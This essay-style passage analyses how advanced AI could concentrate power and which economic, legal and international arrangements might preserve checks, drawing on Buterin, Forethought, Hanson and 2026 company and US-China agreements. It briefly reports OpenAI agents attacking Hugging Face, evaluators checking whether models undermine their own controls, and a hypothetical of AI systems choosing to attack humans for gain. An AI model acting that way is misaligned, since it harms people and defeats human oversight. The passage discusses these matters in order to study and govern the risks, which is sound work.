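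An AI system's price matters as well as its ability. If a system that can replace a skilled employee costs $20,000 a year, a company will buy it to save the employee's salary, but the employee probably can't afford one to start a competing business. Drago and Laine therefore favour cheap, openly available models that people can adapt to their own knowledge. They admit that such tools may help the most talented people most and make incomes less equal.

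In the longer run, Drago and Laine imagine that everyone will have an AI agent that knows their judgement and tastes in detail. The agent would earn money for its owner, and the state would tax the owner. But Mohseni's bargaining model suggests that if ten million agents can all do the same work, they will undercut one another until they earn little more than the price of their computing. An agent would earn more only if its owner had something scarce to contribute. Drago and Laine hope this could be private data or local knowledge, and they advise people to keep such data away from the large AI companies.

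They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. This would keep humans formally in charge of companies, but a handful of people could still own all of them.

The political part of their programme would make governments easier to watch and influence. AI could trace which companies lobbied for a bill and what they probably changed in it. It could also interview large numbers of citizens and give politicians a much fuller picture of their views than opinion polls do. Legislatures and courts would have to work faster, because a president with an AI workforce could otherwise finish carrying out a plan before anyone had ruled on it. Drago and Laine don't expect institutional reforms to last by themselves, because rulers would still have the same reasons to neglect people.

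### Owning a share and being able to defend it

Drago and Laine suggest that governments prepare a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies. The fund would have to pay a set percentage directly to citizens. They also distinguish owned power from borrowed power, which someone else can take back. Even a generous dividend is borrowed power if the state can cancel it.

A citizen computing share shows the difference. Suppose a country has ten million citizens and five million AI chips, and sets aside a million of the chips for its citizens. Each citizen then has a tenth of a chip. If a chip earns $10,000 a year in rent, a share brings in $1,000 a year and all the shares together bring in $10 billion. The country could organise this in three ways:

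| Arrangement | What the government gains by taking the shares | What citizens can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The government owns the chips and pays a dividend | $10 billion a year | Nothing |
| Citizens hold legal title, and companies run the chips | $10 billion a year, if the courts allow it | A fifth of the country's computing, unless the government takes over the data centres |
| The chips run only with their owners' keys | Chips that it can't use | A fifth of the country's computing, unless the government forces people to give up their keys |

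The government could stop the dividend by decree. It could also cut off only the 50,000 people who attended a demonstration, which would save it $50 million and frighten everyone else. The dividend itself would not restrain the government, though votes and courts might.

With legal title, people could rent their chips to a newspaper or an opposition party. A seizure would also affect every owner at once, which would give citizens a shared reason to resist. Suppose that a failed seizure would cost the government the equivalent of $15 billion. If the courts have a 50 percent chance of stopping it, the attempt is worth

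0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5

or a loss of $2.5 billion on average. If the government appoints friendlier judges and that chance drops to 20 percent, the attempt is worth a gain of $5 billion. Legal title is therefore only as strong as the courts. People might also sell their shares when they needed money. Drago and Laine mention Russia, where sudden economic reform after communism let a few oligarchs buy up the country's resources. A law could let people rent out their shares but not sell them.

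Technical protection removes the financial reason for a seizure, because the government can't use the chips it takes. But the government might still seize or disable chips to silence their owners. It could also cut off the owners' electricity, or imprison them until they gave up their keys. Solar panels and batteries would help with electricity, and hosting some chips abroad would keep those out of reach of the police. But if robots and AI surveillance made it easy to threaten ten million people one at a time, the keys would give much less protection.

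Citizens' leverage also depends on their share of the country's computing. A strike by every owner would withdraw 20 percent of it, compared with 8 percent of government income in the earlier tax strike example. If only one owner in ten joined, the strike would withdraw 2 percent. If the country later had 50 million chips and citizens still had a million, even a strike by every owner would withdraw only 2 percent. Citizens would therefore need a legal right to a fixed percentage of all computing, and would have to receive more chips as the total grew.

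Control over one's own chips has practical drawbacks too. Drago and Laine hope that every home might eventually have a powerful AI chip. These chips would need replacing, so their manufacturer would have leverage over the owners. The owners would also need good models to run on them, and openly available models lag behind the best closed ones. Finally, companies run models cheaply by combining many users' requests, which a household can't do. Confidential computing, which keeps a data centre's operator from seeing what its customers run, could be a compromise.

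### AI as a fourth actor

A computing share treats AI as property, whereas *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system counts as an actor if others treat its outputs as decisions, have to plan around it and can't easily bypass it. The paper doesn't claim that such systems are conscious or legal persons. A system that decides who receives welfare payments might qualify, but a spelling checker would not.

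The paper describes how the four actors use five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over how people interpret it, accepted authority and physical force. It also lists ways each actor can check the others. People can vote a government out, boycott a company or refuse to use an AI system. Governments can ban AI systems or switch them off, and companies can limit what the systems can do. AI systems can weaken a government by acting faster than it can regulate, or by spreading falsehoods that damage its legitimacy.

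This helps show where people lack checks. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, a British system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest the decision or turn to another provider. The paper observes that AI systems get their authority from the institutions that use them, and can't apologise or regain trust by themselves. It therefore calls for independent oversight, ways to challenge decisions, and end dates for AI powers that governments adopt in an emergency. It also proposes giving workers access to the data that employers' systems collect about them, and the right to bargain over how those systems manage them.

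But counting AI as a separate actor can make power look more divided than it is. If a president controls the army's robots, the president and the robots are one centre of power, even if the robots choose their own routes. The list also includes strikes among people's checks on companies, but automation weakens strikes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, where courts and legislatures can still enforce new rights. The map is therefore more useful for finding gaps in existing checks than for replacing what those checks depend on.

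### When widely held AI can do mass harm

One reason Ball gives for not decentralising power as far as possible is that a few people might use powerful AI to kill on a huge scale if everyone could run it beyond anybody's control. He writes that the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, and also if individuals lack broad control over the tools they use. He would restrict only a small category of serious risks, as narrowly as possible. If an AI system's action could injure bystanders or damage their property, others should be able to trace that action to a responsible person or organisation, although people could still use AI anonymously in many settings.

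OpenAI, which published the essay, has an interest in its conclusion. It sells access to models that it keeps on its own computers, and the most radical decentralisation would mean giving them away. Ball says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy, but his principles include no specific limit on OpenAI. Still, Buterin, who doesn't sell AI models, also thinks decentralisation can be dangerous. His agreement supports limiting decentralisation, but not letting OpenAI set the limit.

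A simple calculation shows how large the danger could be. Suppose ten million people have AI that could help them start a pandemic, and one in ten million tries each year, which averages one attempt a year. If defences stop 99 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds within fifty years is about 39 percent. If they stop 99.9 percent, it is about 5 percent. If only a thousand people had such AI, and each was just as likely to try, the chance of even one attempt in fifty years would be about 0.5 percent.

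So restricting access looks much safer, but only if the thousand users are as harmless as everyone else. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that the centre is often the source of the danger, and that militaries, which safety laws usually exempt, are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. He proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't give a central authority more power. He expects decentralisation without better defences to end in catastrophe or in permanent rule by someone who offers protection.

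Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the disease, pocket devices detect the virus in a room, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 percent of people wear masks when a device warns them and stay at home when they test positive, and the outbreak dies out. To put invented numbers on this, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60 percent of people take precautions that prevent three-quarters of the infections they would pass on, the number falls to

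1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.75) ≈ 0.83

The outbreak shrinks when the reproduction number is below 1. Without the filters, the number would be 1.65 and the outbreak would grow, even if people took the same precautions. Nobody has to force the remaining 40 percent to take part.

Drago and Laine also recommend several layers of defence, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring of wastewater for new diseases. If three layers each stop 90 percent of attacks independently, together they stop 99.9 percent. Drago and Laine argue that building these defences early would protect the spread of AI as well as people's lives. A large attack that used AI would probably lead frightened governments to take control of the technology, and they might not give it back.

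Timing is the main weakness of this plan. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, but fitting filters in every building takes years. The criticism of his earlier work that Buterin found most convincing was that speeding up good technologies won't be enough if superintelligence is only a few years away. He would first extend legal liability, perhaps even to the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it. If that seemed too weak, he would build the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, would need weekly signatures from three international bodies. Each signature would cover every chip, so these bodies could not single out an opposition party's computers. They would still hold a great deal of power, because they could stop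 everyone's industrial chips at once.

Governments could also restrict particular abilities. Models could refuse to help design viruses but still help people bargain with their employer or organise a protest, since neither requires the dangerous ability. But a government might classify help with protests as dangerous too. It would be safer to let independent bodies decide which abilities to restrict, and to let people challenge those decisions in court.

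### Why equal states can still have powerless citizens

Spreading AI between countries is often easier than spreading it within them, because AI shared between countries goes to governments and large companies. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of AI capability, with the government controlling 95 and citizens controlling 5. Neither country can dominate the other, but each government has 19 times as much capability as its citizens. If a technology-sharing agreement doubles each country's total and the governments keep the gain, the countries are still equal, but each government now has 39 times as much as its citizens. China's technology transfer rules may likewise have helped Chinese companies catch up with foreign ones without giving Chinese citizens more power over their government.

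Competition between equals can make this worse. Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues, which argues that states can't freely choose how to organise their societies because they have to keep up with their rivals. Educated and fairly free citizens have long made a country stronger. If AI ends that connection, a government that looks after its people may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose one country spends a fifth of its AI income on its people's welfare and grows by 8 percent a year, while its rival invests everything and grows by 10 percent. If they start at the same size, the rival's economy is 44 percent larger after twenty years. Verified limits on military AI could reduce this pressure, since a country safe from attack can accept slower growth.

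Having several powers can still help people who are able to leave their country. Buterin wants a multipolar world both to give every person alternatives and to keep any one country from dominating. In the past, a skilled worker could often find another country that wanted them. A country that no longer needs workers has less reason to admit them, but it might welcome people who bring computing power or capital. A government whose citizens could take a fifth of the country's computing power elsewhere would have some reason to make them want to stay, though it might find closing the border easier.

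## The argument that a new balance would emerge in the interim

Training caps, law-following robots and citizens' chips would all need someone to design them and persuade others to adopt them. A more hopeful view is that nobody needs a master plan, because powerful actors who can still hurt one another will settle into a new balance before any of them can rule alone. The argument has four premises:

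1. AI weakens the old checks over a period, not all at once.
2. In that period, several actors have comparable AI and can still hurt one another.
3. Each of them therefore gains from arrangements that will protect it later, and AI makes bargaining and monitoring cheaper.
4. Such arrangements can outlast the leverage that produced them.

This argument is a reconstruction from several writers' claims. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the old checks could wear away gradually. Drexler argues that no competitor in an AI arms race can be sure how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will have or how a war between AI-run forces would end, so each has reason to look for an alternative to fighting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, describes how AI could help rivals negotiate agreements and enforce them. In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason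 to expect existing law to survive even if people have little bargaining power left.

Drexler comes closest to making the whole argument. His scenario ends in "a new equilibrium", in which the great powers keep their autonomy and their remaining conflicts no longer threaten anyone's existence. But the scenario begins with studies, unofficial talks between experts from rival countries and detailed contingency plans, so his equilibrium is partly designed. An emergent equilibrium would be easier to reach, because it would need no such plans and the parties wouldn't have to share a goal. However, nobody has checked whether it would protect people who took no part in it.

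### Law that AI systems keep for one another

In "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson imagined a future in which AI systems are far more capable than people, and compared people in that future to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care more that the locals respect property than that the locals share their values. If AI systems settled their own disputes under the same law that protected people's savings, they would have a reason to keep that law, and people could live on what they owned.

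The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, co-author of *The Polarity Problem*, made a related argument in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AI systems would both prefer peace to conflict, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They argue that if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides would lose future trade by attacking.

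Suppose an AI system could gain 30 by attacking, while trade with people brings it 2 a year, and it values each year 5 percent less than the one before. All future trade is worth 40 to it, so peace is the better choice. If people later have only half as much to offer, the trade is worth 20 and attacking is better.

Hanson's version could survive that change, because people wouldn't need to sell anything as long as AI systems needed the law to deal with each other. But that version depends on whether robbing people would put an AI system's own property at risk. Legal systems have often protected some groups' property while taking that of others. In the nineteenth century, American courts enforced contracts between settlers over land that the government had taken from Native Americans. AI systems could draw a similar line between themselves and humans. Some might object for fear of being excluded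 next, as in Forethought's example of a bloc that keeps shrinking, but those sure of their own position would have less to fear.

### How long the interim could last

The old checks depend on different things, so they are unlikely to fail together. Ministries adopt new software slowly, and missile submarines may stay hidden long after AI has replaced most office workers. But a check can fail suddenly even when what it depends on weakens gradually. In the earlier example of a conspiracy, a power grab became worth attempting when the number of helpers it needed fell from 16 to 15. Actors may also not notice a gradual decline, which leaves them no reason to start bargaining.

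The change might be too fast for bargaining once it began in earnest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if current trends continue until AI systems contribute as much to research as humans do, the AI contribution will keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while the human contribution grows by less than 5 percent. According to the paper, this would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A four-year presidential term would then include as much technological change as 40 years do now. Elections, court cases and treaty talks would not speed up nearly as much. The paper compares the effect to living through a century of ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

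Some evidence of acceleration emerged in November 2026. With Anthropic's permission, the testing organisation METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further. So there was still time to bargain in late 2026, though probably less than a forecaster would have guessed a year before.

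### What a four-month lag means

Several developers had comparable AI at the start of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated in January that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months. The leading American company also changes. In November 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

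The race still looked open a year later. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude had helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and that Google's AI had also begun to produce major proofs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

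A lag measured in months can hide a growing gap in capability. If the follower always reaches each level a fixed time after the leader, the leader's capability is larger by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Time in which capability doubles | Gap after a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| Four months | 2-fold |
| Two months | 4-fold |
| One month | 16-fold |

The follower has made no mistakes, and it is as far behind in time in the last row as in the first. If everyone's pace doubled, as Anthropic's apparently did, a rival four months behind could go from half the leader's capability to a quarter of it. At the Forethought paper's 25-fold yearly growth, a four-month lag would mean the leader had about 2.9 times the follower's research effort.

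The lag could shrink if followers copied faster, or grow if leaders withheld their best models. Comparisons of released models may therefore understate the gap. METR's study of Anthropic included scores for models that the public could not use, and few outsiders see such scores.

A 16-fold gap would leave some kinds of leverage intact. A country doesn't need the best AI to threaten a city with a missile, as long as its missiles survive and get through. But a hospital or bank that relied on a 16-fold weaker AI to defend its computers might be helpless against the leader's hackers. The interim therefore lasts longest for actors whose leverage doesn't depend on keeping up in AI, mainly nuclear powers and suppliers of things nobody else can make.

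Using leverage can also weaken it. In November 2026 the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they could still get because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, the United States will lose this leverage, partly because its limits pushed China to make its own chips.

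### Bargaining before anyone knows the winner

The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He called this the veil of ignorance. Rivals who don't know which of them will win the AI race are in a similar position, because each might lose. Forethought uses this reasoning to explain why powerful people might support safeguards against coups.

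Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100 and the winner takes everything. They could instead agree in advance to give the loser a share, s. If satisfaction again rises with the square root of wealth, a rival that puts its own chance of winning at p should accept the deal when

p√(100 − s) + (1 − p)√s > 10p

The left side is its expected satisfaction with the deal, and the right side is what it can expect without one.

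| Share promised to the loser | Highest chance of winning at which a rival accepts |
|---|---|
| 50 | 71 percent |
| 30 | 77 percent |
| 10 | 86 percent |
| 1 | 95 percent |

Two evenly matched rivals would both agree to split the prize equally. A rival with an 80 percent chance of winning would reject a deal that gave the loser 30 percent of the prize, but would accept one that gave the loser 10 percent. As the likely winner becomes clearer, a deal remains possible for a while, but the loser's share shrinks. A rival that is certain to win has no reason to promise anything.

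All this assumes that the two agree on the odds. If each puts its own chance at 80 percent, both will turn down the deal that gives the loser 30, even though at least one of them must be wrong. President Trump seems confident. At the November 2026 summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said it opposed any "globalist" regulation that could restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Xi Jinping asked for cooperation on safety at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their positions match the table's prediction for a leader and a follower. But Trump may simply dislike international rules, so his position doesn't show that he would sign a deal if the race were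 closer.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress takes off. But governments that don't yet believe in a takeoff won't spend much effort on dividing its results. The best time to reach these agreements is after leaders have begun to take a takeoff seriously and before anyone knows who will win, and that period may be short.

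AI could help rival states use the interim to reach agreements. The paper describes AI delegates that negotiate with one another, report only the final deal and delete everything else. If two states trusted their delegates, they could agree to cap their military data centres without revealing how many chips they have.

The same technology could also make threats more effective. The paper predicts that AI will let states make commitments they can't take back, including commitments to retaliate even when doing so would hurt them too. Imagine two states dividing a disputed resource worth 100. If one binds itself to reject anything less than 80, the other has to choose between 20 and a fight. If both do this at the same moment, their demands total 160 and no deal is possible. If such commitments are easy to make, they could start a race to be the first to make an unreasonable demand. The paper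 also warns that AI could make blackmail easier and give power-seekers expert advice on playing their opponents off against each other.

### What would keep a deal in force

Any such deal still faces the commitment problem. A power that accepted 60 out of 100 has reason to break the deal if it later gains a 90 percent chance of taking all 100 by force, because that chance is worth 90 on average.

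Other powers could give the stronger side a reason to keep the deal. If it would lose 35 because they cut off trade in response to a breach, breaking the deal would be worth 55, which is less than keeping it. Third parties have sometimes gone further and used force, as when a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait after Iraq conquered it in 1990. But that coalition was far stronger than Iraq. A country with the best AI and fully automated industry might face no stronger coalition and need little from trade.

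Treaty-following AI might enforce a deal without relying on anyone's continued goodwill, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a third party could supply the "treaty bots". But no one can yet inspect advanced AI well enough to trust it with this, so a deal made soon would need a simpler means of enforcement.

The most durable deals would change who controls important assets, instead of relying on promises about future behaviour. The Forethought paper recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. If a country agreed to this while it still needed allies, several of them could later shut down part of its AI industry. It could rebuild the missing parts at home, but the others would probably notice and have time to respond. The deal would give the allies a new source of leverage once the original one was gone,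 which is a more reliable reason for it to last than habit or gratitude.

### A balance that leaves most people out

Even if all four premises were true, the new balance would protect only those who had leverage while it formed. Soldiers and workers may lose theirs well before nuclear weapons stop deterring attacks. By the time governments and AI companies start bargaining over long-term arrangements, ordinary people could have little to offer or withhold except their votes, which matter only if officials respect election results.

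A balance of power among states may not protect the people they rule, as Europe after Napoleon shows. The great powers settled their borders at the Congress of Vienna, which ended in 1815, and avoided a general war for decades. But several of their rulers also helped one another against their subjects. In 1821 Austrian troops crushed a constitutional government in Naples with the approval of Russia and Prussia, and two years later a French army restored the Spanish king's absolute power. Powers with automated armies might similarly agree to hand over one another's dissidents or refuse to help one another's opposition parties, and each would see this as protection against foreign interference.

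Law could also survive for the powerful alone. Dubai set up independent English-language courts for its financial district in 2004 to attract foreign business. The courts gave investors reliable protection for their contracts without giving residents the power to replace the emirate's hereditary ruler. AI companies and governments may likewise need only commercial law to deal with one another, which is a serious problem for the hope that this need will lead them to preserve the rule of law as a whole.

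Some protections are harder to limit to a few people. A president and an AI company that distrust each other may both want a court that neither controls, and citizens might be able to use that court too. Competing political parties have sometimes given more people the vote in the hope of gaining supporters. Ordinary people's best chance is therefore to get their protections written into rules the powerful also need, while elections still decide who makes those rules.

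### The nuclear balance from 1945 to 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union are the best historical example for the interim argument because they reached a stable stalemate without an overall plan. They had first tried to agree on one. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once a system of inspections and penalties was in place, and no state could veto the penalties.

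The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, which would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check what the Soviets were building. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to stop their own bomb project and admit inspectors while the Americans still had their weapons. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The failure fits the veil-of-ignorance argument, since one side already knew that it was ahead.

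Each side then built bombers, missiles and submarines for its own protection. By the late 1960s neither could expect to disarm the other. This part of the balance emerged without a plan, since neither side had set out to make its rival secure. The designed parts mostly came later, and some were prompted by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and in August they joined Britain in a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 they limited missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Spy satellites, which didn't exist when Baruch made his proposal, let each side count the other's launchers without sending inspectors.

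This history is encouraging in several ways. Bitter enemies made deals once they were evenly matched, and new technology made the deals easier to check. Public alarm about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth also put pressure on governments to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air.

A new balance may not have 27 years to form after AI, as it did after the atomic bomb. The four-year American lead in nuclear weapons didn't grow, because a bomb doesn't help its owner design better bombs, but an AI lead might grow if AI helps its owner design better AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical nuclear age that runs at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later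 wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. At ten times the speed, the period from Hiroshima to the 1972 treaties would take less than three years.

The history also offers little support for the claim that deals last after one side loses its leverage. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been and could not stop it. The balance survived because Russia still had enough warheads to destroy American cities. The treaties had made the stalemate safer and cheaper, but it still depended on fear of such an attack.

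Most countries had little say in the nuclear balance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other countries to give up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of future disarmament. Those other countries still benefited from a lower risk of nuclear war. However, a secure deterrent did not help Soviet citizens change their government.

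### What AI companies agreed to in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators deep access to its work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. No law required either promise. Public alarm after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face gave both companies a reason to act, and each had a rival to keep up with. If a balance between AI companies were to emerge by itself, it might well start with voluntary promises made under this kind of pressure.

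Anthropic followed up in October. A team from METR began to receive employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company was also working with two other evaluators and talking to more. It said evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess.

OpenAI's arrangement came a month later and was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According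 to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms didn't meet Altman's promise. He quoted Apollo's account of what it may publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't report what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, which is valuable because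 readers will at least know that something is missing. But the promise had shrunk within about two months, and the details are too technical for most of the public to punish the company for it.

Openness can also help rivals speed up. Anthropic removed a lot from METR's report on its pace of development, and McCandlish admitted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the full details would have shown other companies how to go faster. Some figures may be safer to share. In November OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time. It asked other developers to do the same and proposed the measure as a way to pace development. Any mutual slowdown would require each company to see whether the others were slowing down, which would be possible if they all published honest figures. But publication is voluntary,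 so a company that wanted to race could withhold its figures.

The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September covers some of the same ground. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering giving it legal force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials met the companies again on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

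Dates make it easier to notice a broken promise, but they don't settle who decides whether an audit is good enough. Desai, whose own firm sells AI assessments, raises this problem in *Schellman CEO* (2026). The government is also poorly placed to judge the results if it relies increasingly on companies to assess and control their own systems, according to a report covered in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026). A company that knows more about its models than the officials overseeing them has leverage over those officials.

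One of the old checks was still working in November, when California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order OpenAI to hand over evidence that it could withhold from an assessor, such as its Slack messages. In the interim, the new voluntary arrangements may matter more for the evidence they provide to courts, legislators and voters who still have real power than for what they can enforce.

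### What Washington and Beijing agreed to

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to hold what the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. The agreement came within months of the Hugging Face attack, much as the nuclear hotline came within months of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

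An AI hotline is harder to use than a nuclear one, because officials may not know that an incident has happened. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share and find technical staff to handle them. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

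The next step was slightly larger than he suggested. Before the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, the leaders agreed to establish what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. It is unclear whether officials held a formal session of the dialogue by the deadline. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their dispute over chips continued, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,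 tech disputes linger*.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers a wider range of military action, and the idea has now survived a change of American president. The agreement is easier to keep than a training cap because neither side has to slow its research. But it does little to limit a shift in power, since a country could build much stronger AI and still keep a human in command. Neither government has announced a way to check that the other is complying.

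For people inside each country, how many humans are involved matters more than whether at least one is. Under the agreement as Bessent described it, a president who personally ordered a robot army into action would apparently satisfy the rule. An unlawful order that once needed fifty people to comply might need only one besides the president, and nobody could refuse it if the president were the one human involved.
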